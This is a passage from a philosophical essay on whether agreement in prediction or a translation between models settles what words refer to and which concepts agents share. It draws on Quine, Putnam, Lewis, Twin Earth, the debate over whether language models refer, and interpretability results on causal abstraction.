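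In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used people's judgments of how similar colours are to study the structure of colour experience. Their program aligned the judgments of different groups without information about which colours corresponded. They report that, for people with typical colour vision, the best alignment matched the colours correctly. The program could not align the judgments of colour-blind people with those of people with typical vision.

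*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that the best alignment between participants with red-green colour blindness and those with typical vision matched only 7.5 per cent of the colours correctly (7 out of 93). Yet when the colours are paired correctly, the two groups' similarity judgments have a correlation of 0.57. The groups agree on the broad arrangement of colours, but not closely enough to recover the pairing from the similarities alone. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the people with typical vision, the correlation was 0.67, but the alignment matched only one of the 93 colours, as expected by chance.

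In Xu and Kanan's analysis of the 93-colour data, the alignment program always swapped at least two nearly identical colours, but its average error was only about 5 per cent of the distance across the whole set. They also found that people's judgments of the nine evenly spaced hues are not symmetrical. A thorough search matched these hues perfectly every time but failed on the artificial ring.

A failed alignment is harder to interpret, because noisy judgments would also make it fail. *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (Bosten and Franklin, 2025) raises this problem for a related study of children and adults, showing that greater noise in the children's data can explain the apparent differences between the age groups.

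They also doubt that such results reveal anything about what colours are like to the person who sees them. But *New Scientist* described the alignment research as "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour, according to IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*.

The alignments do support a more limited conclusion. If no way of swapping colours preserves the similarities between them, Bob can't have Alice's experiences matched to different colours and still make the same judgments as she does. But he may have colour experiences of a kind she has never had, which resemble each other in exactly the way hers do. The program would then align the two systems perfectly, and Alice and Bob would agree about the colour of every tomato and lemon. Palmer concluded that behaviour can reveal how a person's experiences are related but not what they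 are like in themselves. Some philosophers think there is nothing to an experience beyond its relations to other experiences and to behaviour, so they would say that Alice and Bob have the same experiences. The similarity judgments can't settle that dispute, since both sides predict the same judgments.

### Newman's objection

Matching by relations can also fail because it is too easy. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. When we hear notes of different pitches, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series, but not what the causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

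Two systems have the same structure if one can pair their members so that a relation holds between members of one exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the other. Newman's example is a group of people and a map with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. If there are four people and each knows two of the others, the map is a ring. We can give a spoon, the Moon, the number seven and Napoleon the same structure by listing the pairs spoon–Moon, Moon–seven, seven–Napoleon and Napoleon–spoon, and calling two things related if their pair is on the list.

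In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so a collection of things can be given any structure that its size allows. If we claim only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we are therefore claiming only that the world contains enough things. Hilary Putnam later used a similar rearrangement of things to argue that the truth of our sentences doesn't determine what our words refer to.

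The obvious reply is that only real relations count, such as two people being acquainted, and not relations such as being on my list. Newman answers with a counterexample. Suppose we call four things a, α, β and γ. The relation "named by letters from different alphabets" holds between a and each of the others, and it is more than a list of pairs. It is trivial, but to exclude it, one has to say that only *important* relations count. If all we know about relations in the unperceived world is which things they connect, we can't tell which are important. Importance would have to be a basic feature of the world, which Newman thought absurd. David Lewis later defended a similar view, that some properties and relations are more natural than others.

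Russell accepted that Newman's article was right about structure in a letter to him dated 24 April 1928, the month the article appeared, according to BRACERS (2011), a catalogue of Russell's letters. Newman suggested that we must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to be close together in space and time. Finding the world's structure under that relation would then be a real discovery. But Newman saw that this weakens Russell's position, because if we know one thing about the world that isn't structure, we may know others.

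The experiments with concepts avoid the objection because they specify the relation in advance. Alice and Bob both rate similarity, and neither can redefine it to make the pairing work. It is less clear which relation to use with neural networks, because the distances between a network's lists of numbers depend partly on arbitrary choices.

Syrota and colleagues therefore measure distances in the data. If the data are photographs, the distance between two of them is the length of the shortest path from one to the other through other possible photographs. We can compute these distances from each network's representation, and they will be the same for any two networks that represent the photographs smoothly and keep them all distinct. This is a good way to decide which relation counts, but it relies on observables that both networks share, so it goes beyond matching by relations alone.

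A network given only pictures and one given only text share no such observables. To compare them, Roads and Love had to assume that appearing in the same photographs is a similar enough relation to appearing in the same sentences. They could test this assumption only because they already knew which words went with which pictures.

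## Does agreement in prediction settle what words refer to?

The theorems and experiments so far compare one agent with another, but reference is a relation between words and things. Even a perfect match between Alice's words and Bob's would therefore show only which of her words correspond to which of his, not what those words refer to. Two lines of argument suggest that agreement in prediction doesn't settle reference. Quine and Putnam reinterpret a speaker's words so that they refer to different things while every sentence the speaker accepts stays true. Putnam and Tyler Burge describe speakers who have the same expectations but whose words refer to different things because their surroundings differ.

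### Exchanging words

In an example from 1975, Quine exchanges the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new theory contradicts the original, since molecules contain electrons according to one and electrons contain molecules according to the other. Both make the same predictions because neither word occurs in sentences that report observations. In a passage that Johannesson quotes, Quine remarks that the man in the street would see only a difference in terminology.

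Under Quine's test, two formulations express the same theory if they make the same predictions and replacing each predicate in the first with an expression from the second turns the first into the second. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that this test is too lenient. Suppose Alice's theory is that exactly one thing exists, and it is round and red. Bob's theory is that exactly one thing exists and it is round, which leaves open whether it is red. Replacing "round" with "round and red" turns his theory into hers, so the two pass the test even though hers implies more than his.

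A stricter test requires translations in both directions that undo each other, but it can still count conflicting theories as equivalent. Suppose Alice's theory is "There is exactly one thing, and it is round," and Bob's is "There is exactly one thing, and it is not round." Translating "round" as "not round" in both directions makes the theories equivalent under this test. That is correct if Bob uses "round" for things that aren't round, just as Dan used "bias" for the probability of tails. If he uses the word as Alice does, they disagree. The translation doesn't show how Bob uses the word, so *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) also requires equivalent theories to have the same interpretation.

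Two theories can make the same predictions and still differ in more than wording. Johannesson proves that any consistent theory that postulates infinitely many unobservable things, and whose axioms a computer could list, has a rival that contradicts it and has the same observable consequences, but isn't the same theory in other words. But even if two people accept exactly the same sentences, that may not settle whether their words refer to the same things.

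### A cat and a dog

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) keeps the sentences the same but swaps the things their words refer to. Suppose the world contains only a cat called Tabby, who purrs, and a dog called Rex, who barks and chases Tabby. The table gives two ways to interpret the words.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabby" | the cat | the dog |
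| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "is a cat", "purrs" | true of the cat | true of the dog |
| "is a dog", "barks" | true of the dog | true of the cat |
| "chases" | holds from the dog to the cat | holds from the cat to the dog |

"Rex chases Tabby" is true on the usual interpretation. On the swapped one, "Rex" refers to the cat, "Tabby" refers to the dog, and "chases" applies to the cat and the dog, in that order, so the sentence is still true. "Tabby chases Rex" is false on both interpretations. "Every cat purrs" stays true, because the dog is now the only thing that "cat" applies to, and "purrs" applies to it too. The predicates have to change along with the names, because otherwise "Tabby is a cat" would become false.

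The same method works for any number of things. Let f be a rule that pairs each thing with exactly one thing, so that nothing is left out or used twice. If a relation word used to apply to x and y, let it now apply to f(x) and f(y). Then every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "every".

Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, calls such a rule a proxy function. In one of his examples, the name "Tabitha" refers to the whole cosmos except the cat Tabitha, and the other words for bodies change to match. Observation doesn't rule this out, because we learn to say "There's a rabbit" when we see certain things, and we would say it on the same occasions whatever "rabbit" referred to. So Alice and Bob could agree about every sentence on every occasion, even if her word "rabbit" refers to rabbits and his refers to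 the rest of the cosmos.

Quine accepts this result. He holds that a word refers to something only relative to a way of translating it, and that "rabbit" refers to rabbits when we take our own language at face value. He distinguishes this result from his more controversial claim, based on a linguist's attempts to translate an unknown language, that two good translations can disagree about whole sentences.

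Agreement on more predictions still doesn't settle what words refer to. Alice's and Bob's models of fire and smoke agreed until someone switched on a smoke machine, but two interpretations of a sentence can agree under every intervention. Putnam showed this in 1981 by reinterpreting "A cat is on a mat". If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. If no cat is on a mat, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. The reinterpreted sentence is true in the first two cases and false in the third, since no cherry is ever on a quark, so it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the ordinary one.

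How far the problem spreads depends on what counts as observable. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam at first lets words like "red" and "touches" keep their usual application to things people can see and feel. "Cat" then still refers to cats, and only the referents of words for unobservable things, such as "electron", can change. But if the only observables are a person's own sensations, the referents of "cat" and "dog" can change too.

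According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, which implies that even a theory that passes every test we could set might be false. If the theory is consistent, some interpretation makes it true, and Putnam asks what could make this the wrong interpretation. He did not accept that reference is radically indeterminate. His own answer is that to understand a word is to know how to use it, so we don't need a further step to connect "cat" to the right animals.

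### Causes

It seems obvious that "cat" refers to cats because cats have caused people to say it. A causal theory of reference requires this causal link between a word and what it refers to. The theory should therefore exclude the swapped interpretation, on which "cat" refers to dogs, because dogs usually cause people to say "dog".

Putnam replies that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. Suppose we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to the animals that cause people to say 'cat'" to our other beliefs. We can reinterpret "cause" and "refers" along with the other words, so that the new sentence is true even if "cat" refers to dogs. Unless something already connects the word "cause" to causation, adding sentences that contain it won't settle what other words refer to.

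Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that the causal theory requires words to stand in the right causal relation to things, rather than requiring a sentence about causes to come out true. "Cat" doesn't stand in that relation to dogs, however anyone interprets the word "cause". Lewis admits that a determined sceptic can't lose the debate, because the sceptic can always ask what determines the reference of the words used to explain reference. But the explanation may still be correct even if the sceptic can keep asking this.

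I think Lewis is right to distinguish the constraint from the description of it. Putnam can still ask why reference should depend on causation and not on some other relation that fits everything we say. Lewis replies that we didn't make it so by deciding how to use the word "refer", and that it is a mistake to assume we stipulated every fact about reference.

Causation may also leave a word with too many candidate referents. Whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "rabbit", so do the side of the rabbit facing them and the light it reflects. A causal theory has to specify which of these causes the word refers to. Lewis thinks that causal theories often work but not always, and he looks elsewhere for the missing constraint.

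### Natural candidates

Lewis, adapting an idea from G. H. Merrill, proposes that some things and classes are better suited to be referents than others because they match real divisions in nature. One bad candidate is the thing made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Among classes, silver things are a better candidate than metal things, and metal things are better than green things. The best candidates are the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are worse the longer their definitions in those terms. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances choosing natural referents against making what people say true. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism.

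Suppose there are as many cats as dogs, and the proxy function pairs each cat with a dog. "Cat" then refers to dogs, which are just as natural a class as cats, so naturalness doesn't exclude the swap if we consider that word alone. It excludes the swap only when we interpret the language as a whole, because almost every other predicate then applies to a very unnatural class. For example, "weighs four kilograms" has to apply to every dog whose partner is a four-kilogram cat, every cat whose partner is a four-kilogram dog, and every four-kilogram thing that is neither a cat nor a dog.

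Lewis's appeal to naturalness also doesn't rule out some of the alternatives. Quine suggested that "rabbit" might refer to everything in the cosmos except rabbits, to parts of rabbits that are still attached, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. In a footnote, Lewis concedes that the attached parts and brief stages are at most a little less natural than rabbits.

Robert Williams raised a more serious problem in 2007. Any consistent theory also has an interpretation on which all its words are about the natural numbers. A definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long. The length of the definitions in the number interpretation depends on the complexity of our language and theory, not on that of the physical world. So if the world is complicated enough and our language is simple enough, the number interpretation has shorter definitions, and Lewis's rule makes "cat"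 refer to a set of numbers. This is worse than indeterminacy, because reference would be settled wrongly. A defender of Lewis's idea could try another measure of naturalness, but would have to justify it without assuming that "cat" refers to cats.

Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Lewis ever held the theory now attributed to him, and argues that Lewis's own account of language gives reasons to reject it. On that account, the meanings of sentences depend on conventions among people who already have beliefs and intentions. Brian Weatherson accepts many of Schwarz's criticisms but thinks naturalness plays a role one step earlier, in determining what people believe. *Putnam's Paradox* gives them some support. Lewis writes there that it would be better to start with beliefs and desires and then go on to language, and that he starts with language only because Putnam does. But he adds that starting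 with beliefs and desires would probably just move the problem elsewhere.

Weatherson's version may be more plausible, but it helps less with Alice and Bob. Suppose "grue" applies to green things first seen before 2050 and to blue things not seen before then. Naturalness gives us a reason to think that someone who has seen many green emeralds expects the rest to be green and not grue. But "green" and "grue" give different predictions about emeralds first seen after 2050. If Alice and Bob are predictively equivalent, they already agree about such cases, and we still need to explain why Alice's words refer to rabbits and not to the rest of the cosmos.

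### White rabbits

In 1975 Gareth Evans argued that the way people combine words limits what those words can refer to. Suppose "rabbit" refers to attached parts of rabbits, and "white" has its usual meaning. Then people should be willing to say "white rabbit" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, since the foot is a white rabbit part, but they aren't. Saying that "white" applies to the parts of white animals would avoid this problem, but "white" would then need different rules for different nouns, because people also talk about white paper and about the white foot of a brown rabbit.

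Quine similarly observes that "blue pebble" means more than that something blue and a pebble are both present, since a white pebble beside a blue flower would satisfy that. The blue has to cover the pebble, so speakers have to keep track of where one pebble ends and the next begins. Evans thinks this is a reason to say that their word refers to whole pebbles and not to parts of them.

This is a good argument against reinterpreting one word at a time, but it doesn't directly exclude a proxy function, which reinterprets all the words together. If "rabbit" applies to the cosmos minus each rabbit, and "white" applies to the cosmos minus each white thing, "white rabbit" is true on exactly the same occasions as before. Evans can reply that an interpretation should also explain how speakers manage to use their words. Speakers would have to look at a rabbit to find out whether "white" applies to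 the cosmos minus that rabbit, so mentioning the rest of the cosmos adds nothing to the explanation. I find this convincing, but it means predictions alone don't settle reference. We also need a standard for good explanations of what speakers do.

### The same expectations in different places

Let us now assume that something does exclude the strange interpretations. There is a second difficulty, which doesn't involve reinterpreting anyone's words.

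Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a chemical composition other than H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain. Suppose the year is 1750, when nobody on either planet knows the liquid's composition. Alice lives on Earth and Twin Alice on Twin Earth. They have the same experiences and expect the same things of what they each call "water". Putnam concludes that Alice's word refers to H2O and Twin Alice's refers to XYZ.

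Alice and Bob predicted coin flips equally well with different latents, whereas Alice and Twin Alice make the same predictions with the same latents, connected in the same way. If Alice's and Twin Alice's words still refer to different things, then even a complete comparison of what is inside two agents cannot establish that their words refer to the same thing.

In 1750, Alice and her Twin Earth counterpart would make the same predictions even about chemical tests, since both are equally unsure what a chemist would find. They have the same model but will receive different data. The test results would lead them to different beliefs about the composition of what they call water, and their predictions would then differ. Putnam's claim is about the period before the tests. If someone had handed Alice a glass of XYZ in 1750 and she had called it water, she would have been wrong, although nobody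 could have shown it.

Someone could object that in 1750 "water" applied to both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Some words do cover two substances. "Jade", for example, refers to two different minerals that look alike. But if chemists changed the meaning of "water", they wouldn't have discovered what people had been drinking all along when they drank water.

Putnam's other example is about ordinary trees. Suppose Alice can't tell an elm from a beech. She thinks of both as large deciduous trees, and apart from their names, she expects the same things of both. Yet her word "elm" refers to elms and her word "beech" to beeches, so if she points at a beech and says "That's an elm", she is wrong. A botanist has far more detailed expectations about the leaves and bark of elms, but she and Alice both use "elm" to refer to the same trees. Putnam explains this by a division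 of linguistic labour, in which most speakers rely on a few experts who can recognise what a word applies to.

Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in 1979. In his example, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that it is painful and common in old people. He also believes his own arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh. He seems to have had a false belief about arthritis all along, because otherwise the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

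Burge then imagines that the patient has the same body, experiences and habits of speech, but lives in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains of this kind in the thigh. When he tells the doctor there that he has arthritis in his thigh, he may well be right. But he isn't expressing a belief about arthritis, because nobody in that community has a word for just that disease. So what the patient believes, and not only what his word refers to, depends partly on how other people use the word.

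Together, the examples suggest that making the same predictions is neither necessary nor sufficient for two speakers to refer to the same thing. The elm case is the hardest to dismiss, since most people use many words they couldn't apply correctly themselves.

### A narrower kind of meaning

Internalists reply that Alice and Twin Alice share a kind of meaning, called narrow meaning, even if their words refer to different liquids. On one version of this view, developed by David Chalmers among others, narrow meaning is a rule that determines what a word refers to from the speaker's surroundings. The rule for "water" might be "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here". The same rule picks out H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, just as two people in different cities can use "here" in the same way but refer to different places.

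Lewis includes similar rules in his account. A description that determines a word's referent can mention the speaker's planet. It can also mention the speaker's words, so Alice's "beech" might refer to whatever trees gave rise, in the right way, to her use of the word. This explains how she can refer to beeches and elms without being able to tell them apart.

The reply has limits. If Alice thinks of elms as the trees that experts call elms, while a botanist thinks of them in terms of leaves and bark, the two share a reference but not a narrow meaning. We also can't tell from narrow meaning alone whether two speakers contradict each other, because we need to know what each of them refers to. If Alice says "Water contains hydrogen" and Twin Alice says "Water doesn't contain hydrogen", both may be right, since they are talking about different liquids.

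It is also unclear how much the reply helps when two agents share only their predictions. Alice and Twin Alice are exact copies, so they follow the same rules. Alice and Bob aren't copies, so their rules may differ. Alice might take "the bias" to be whatever feature of the coin makes it land heads as often as it does. Bob's urn doesn't represent any hidden feature of the coin, so he may have no rule that would pick it out, even though he predicts every flip as she does.

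### What a translation theorem adds

Wentworth and Lorell discuss a problem they trace to Quine: models that make the same predictions can have completely different internal structures. Their answer is a guarantee that Bob can compute Alice's natural latent. It resolves the problem where natural latents exist, but it doesn't address Quine's point about proxy functions.

The theorem compares variables by the information they carry. If Bob can compute Alice's latent from his, he can also compute any one-to-one relabelling of hers, because such a relabelling loses no information. A proxy function exchanges referents one-to-one, so the theorem does not distinguish the original referents from the exchanged ones. For example, Dan's "bias" carries exactly the same information as Alice's.

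Ordinary correlations cause the same difficulty. Suppose the shoe factory uses a separate mould for each size, and each size has its own price. Then size, mould and price always go together, and Alice's latent might stand for any of them. The theorem guarantees that Bob can work out the latent's value, which is enough for him to predict what she will say about a box, but it doesn't determine whether she is talking about sizes, moulds or prices. Other observations, such as prices during a sale, could separate these, but they would be outside the set on which the two agents agreed.

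The theorem also assumes some reference. Alice and Bob have to agree on which shoe is X1 and which is X2, so both must already be able to refer to the shoes. Twin Alice doesn't meet this condition, because her X1 is a glass of liquid on another planet. We can compare her model with Alice's by pairing the two glasses, but this compares the roles the glasses play, not predictions about the same glass.

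Natural latents could still be part of an answer. Lewis needed some candidates for reference to be better than others, and he ranked them by the length of their definitions in physics. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions pick out a variable by its place in a probability distribution, and for a given pair of observables only one variable meets them, up to relabelling. This would give two speakers the same short list of things worth naming. Unlike Lewis's natural properties, though, the list depends on how the speakers divide up what they observe.

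### Do language models refer?

A language model trained only on text is in an extreme version of this situation, because its only observables are words. Putnam described the problem in 1980, when psychologists had begun to compare the brain to a computer with an internal language. He asked how the words of that language could apply to anything outside the computer if the program for using them deals only with what is inside.

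Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies so well that it can cut the cable and pretend to be one of the people. Then the other person, who is being attacked by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

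Current language models give sensible answers to requests like the one about the bear, so the example no longer works as a prediction about behaviour. But the argument about reference doesn't depend on that prediction, because even if the octopus predicted every message perfectly, a proxy function could reassign the words "bear" and "stick" to other things without changing any message.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that reference matters less than Bender and Koller suppose. People understand many words that don't refer to anything one could point at. On their view, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. A language model's internal states may stand in many of the same relations, which researchers could check by studying those states. A model could then mean something by its words without referring to anything. Their view faces the problem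 Newman raised for Russell, however, since relations alone don't determine what the related things are.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023) argue instead that language models may refer, for the reasons Putnam and Saul Kripke gave about people. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. They still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they got it from others in a chain that leads back to him. The words in a model's training text also have histories that connect them to people, trees and liquids, so the text is more than form, and the model may inherit those connections as Alice inherits the reference of "elm" from botanists.

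This only works if the model is part of the chain. If ants happened to trace the name "Peano" in the sand, they wouldn't be referring to anyone. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam mentions two intentions that maintain reference: to preserve it from one use to the next, and to cooperate with other speakers in fixing it. So Mandelkern and Linzen's argument raises the question of whether a language model has such intentions, or needs them.

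Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) try to explain reference without appealing to intentions. On their account, an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping it, and training can similarly select a network's states. Training a model only to predict text might give its states only the function of predicting text. But if people then reward it for accurate answers, they select states that track the world. On this view, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. One difficulty is that people reward answers that seem accurate to them, so the states might instead acquire the function of tracking what people believe.

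New names are a harder case for the idea that models inherit reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald pointed out in 2024 that a language model can make up a name that occurs nowhere in its training text and go on using it for one particular thing. If the name refers, nobody else's use of it can explain why. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of their own, at least on accounts where a system has such states if they best explain its behavior.

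In 2025, Steffen Koch used Kripke's account to argue that names in a model's output refer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went much further. They start from what models visibly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and infer that models have the beliefs, knowledge and intentions that these activities involve. If that is right, a model can refer the way a person does. A critic will object to the first step, because the dispute is partly about whether a model really answers a question or only produces text that people can use as an answer.

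These views have different implications for Twin Earth. Suppose engineers on each planet train a language model on local text from 1750, and the two models end up identical, so they give the same probability to every possible continuation of every text. According to Bender and Koller, neither model refers to anything by "water". According to Piantadosi and Hill, the two models mean the same thing by it, because the word has the same role in both. If Mandelkern and Linzen's argument succeeds, one model refers to H2O and the other to XYZ. A third copy that came about by chance, on a computer that had never processed any text, would make the same predictions too. But it would have no history from which its words could inherit a reference, and no training that could have given its states a function.

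## Is a variable that can be translated the same concept?

Two people's words can refer to the same thing while the people think of it through different concepts. Someone can know Venus as a bright star in the evening sky without knowing that it is also the bright star in the morning sky. The translation theorems compare two variables only by whether one determines the other. This may be too weak a test for having the same concept, because variables that determine each other can still be useful for very different things. But a stricter test can easily imply that no two people share any concepts.

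### An encrypted temperature

Suppose Alice records the temperature of a room every hour, and Bob records the same number after encrypting it with a fixed key. Each temperature has exactly one encrypted version, so their variables are isomorphic. Alice can see at once that 21 degrees is warmer than 19, but Bob has to decrypt the same two readings to tell which is warmer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that captures this difference. Choose a family of prediction methods, for example all those that a certain computer can carry out in a second. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

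lowest average surprise about Y without X − lowest average surprise about Y with X,

where both terms allow only methods from the family. If the family contains every possible method, this is the ordinary mutual information, and Alice's and Bob's records are equally informative. If no method in the family can break the encryption, Bob's record contains almost no usable information about whether the room is warm. Decrypting it creates usable information, although no calculation can increase mutual information.

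A translation can also be practical in only one direction. If Alice stores two very large prime numbers and Bob stores their product, each can in principle compute what the other has. But multiplying is far easier than factoring, so in practice Bob may be unable to recover Alice's primes.

How hard a variable is to translate also depends on who is translating it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Bob could use it to compare two temperatures, but the answer would be encrypted too, so he would need the key to act on it. A machine could do all its reasoning this way and decrypt only its final decisions. It would use temperature much as Alice does, although its internal activity would look like noise to anyone without the key. So an agent may have a concept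 even if outsiders find the variable hard to read. What the agent can do with the variable is better evidence of whether it has the concept.

### Which translations count?

If any function counts as a translation, almost any system seems to have almost any concept. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves a result of this kind for a test stricter than translatability. In this test, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable and looks for a map that converts a network's activity into a list of numbers, a few of which should stand for that variable. The researcher then replaces those few numbers with the ones from a different input, converts the list back into activity and runs the rest of the network. If the map is right, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's would.

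They show that if the map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task passes this test for every algorithm that solves the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activity, and that at every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it. Roughly, because the activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can itself compute the algorithm's answer and produce activity that makes the network give that answer.

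The experiments gave an even stronger result than the theorem. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. It has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Even networks with random weights passed the test perfectly when the maps were complicated, though they couldn't do the task. Only a fully trained network came close with linear maps.

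*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can be misleading too, even though they can do little computation of their own. In a simplified version of its example, one direction in a language model's activity controls the next verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". Someone adds a neuron that is −2 when the sentence is about a man and 2 when it is about a woman, and that affects nothing else in the model. The verb direction and the neuron add up to −3 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and a linear map can treat this sum as a single variable. Replacing the man's −3 with the woman's 1, while keeping the difference between the two numbers fixed, adds 2 to each. The verb direction moves from −1 to 1, and the model writes "the man are". This test suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, which it never does. The researchers found features of this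 kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map passes the test, but argues that a good explanation must also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgments, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, she had at most a concept of sameness for faces.

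This requirement excludes many contrived maps. For example, a map that Sutter and colleagues tested failed on sentences with names it hadn't been fitted to. By contrast, Bob uses the majority in his urn to tell which side Alice thinks the coin favours, and this rule works for urns he has never seen. But how far a translation has to generalize depends on what someone wants to explain, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* expects the right restrictions to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

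### Grue and bleen

One could also require the translation to be simple. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", from the 1950s, shows that simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts with. As before, "grue" covers green things first seen before 2050 and blue things not seen before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours.

Suppose Gail grew up speaking of grue and bleen. She expects emeralds first seen before 2050 to be grue and all others to be bleen. This amounts to expecting all emeralds to be green, so she and Alice make the same predictions. If they know when a stone was first seen, each can work out the other's word for its colour. Without the date, knowing one word may not help at all in working out the other. For example, if a stone is equally likely to be green or blue, and equally likely to be first seen before or after 2050, learning that it is grue leaves the probability that it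 is green at one half. So colour can be translated together with the date, but not alone.

Alice may object that "grue" is a complicated word because its definition mentions a date. Gail can reply that "green" means "grue and first seen before 2050, or bleen and not seen before then", which mentions a date too. Goodman concluded that we can't separate good predicates from bad ones by their form. He argued that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more predictions.

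People with ordinary eyes can also see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but they need the date to tell whether it is grue. The vocabularies also affect learning. If Alice and Gail both generalize from emeralds seen before 2050, and both prefer the rule that is shortest in their own words, Alice will conclude that all emeralds are green and Gail that all emeralds are grue, so they will disagree about the emeralds of 2050. To predict as Alice does, Gail has to accept a rule that is longer in her words. Even if she does so for emeralds, she may not for the next kind of stone. She and Alice can therefore agree about everything so far and still learn different things later, like the two networks that drew the same skull but responded differently to further training.

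### Equal sides and equal angles

No restriction on translations can separate two concepts that always apply to the same things. For example, a triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles. A variable that records whether a triangle is equilateral therefore always has the same value as one that records whether it is equiangular, and translating one into the other leaves the value unchanged.

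Yet a pupil can know that a triangle has equal sides and still wonder whether its angles are equal. Gottlob Frege held that two sentences express different thoughts if someone who understands both can accept one and doubt the other. By this test, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" express different concepts.

Some mathematical theories of concepts can't make this distinction. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) explains that formal concept analysis defines a concept by a set of objects together with all the properties those objects share. Equilateral triangles share both equal sides and equal angles, so the theory has one concept where Frege has two. Including four-sided figures separates the two properties, because a rhombus has equal sides but usually not equal angles. But a pupil who has never thought about four-sided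 figures can still wonder whether a triangle with equal sides must also have equal angles.

A natural explanation is that the two concepts have different roles in reasoning. From "equilateral", the pupil immediately infers that any two sides have the same length, but needs a proof to infer that the angles are equal. According to inferential role semantics, what makes a concept the one it is are the evidence that leads people to apply it and the conclusions they draw when they do. The theory also explains the difference between a temperature and its encrypted version. It distinguishes Alice's bias from Bob's count, since only the bias supports conclusions about bending the coin.

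### If every belief counts

Frege also required that different people be able to have the same thought, a requirement philosophers call publicity. If thoughts were private, he argued, we would have to speak of "my Pythagorean theorem" and "your Pythagorean theorem", and neither of us could contradict the other.

Inferential role semantics has trouble explaining how people with different beliefs can share a concept. Any belief about dogs can affect what a person infers from "That's a dog". If all these inferences help to determine the concept, two people have the same concept of a dog only if they have all the same beliefs about dogs. Those beliefs involve other concepts, such as animals and barking, so the two people must agree about these as well. This view, that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the others, is called semantic holism. *How Can I Know What You Think?*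 (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) reports that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reject holism because it would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible.

One could avoid holism by letting only some inferences determine a concept. Perhaps someone who doubts that bachelors are unmarried lacks the concept of a bachelor, while someone who doubts that bachelors are untidy just has a different opinion. But this requires a distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone, which philosophers call analytic, and ordinary beliefs. Quine argued that there is no such distinction. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, list its absence among Fodor's familiar complaints against theories that identify a concept by its place in a web of beliefs. A defender could reply that the distinction may be vague but still useful, since people usually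 agree about the clearest cases.

### Similar positions in different spaces

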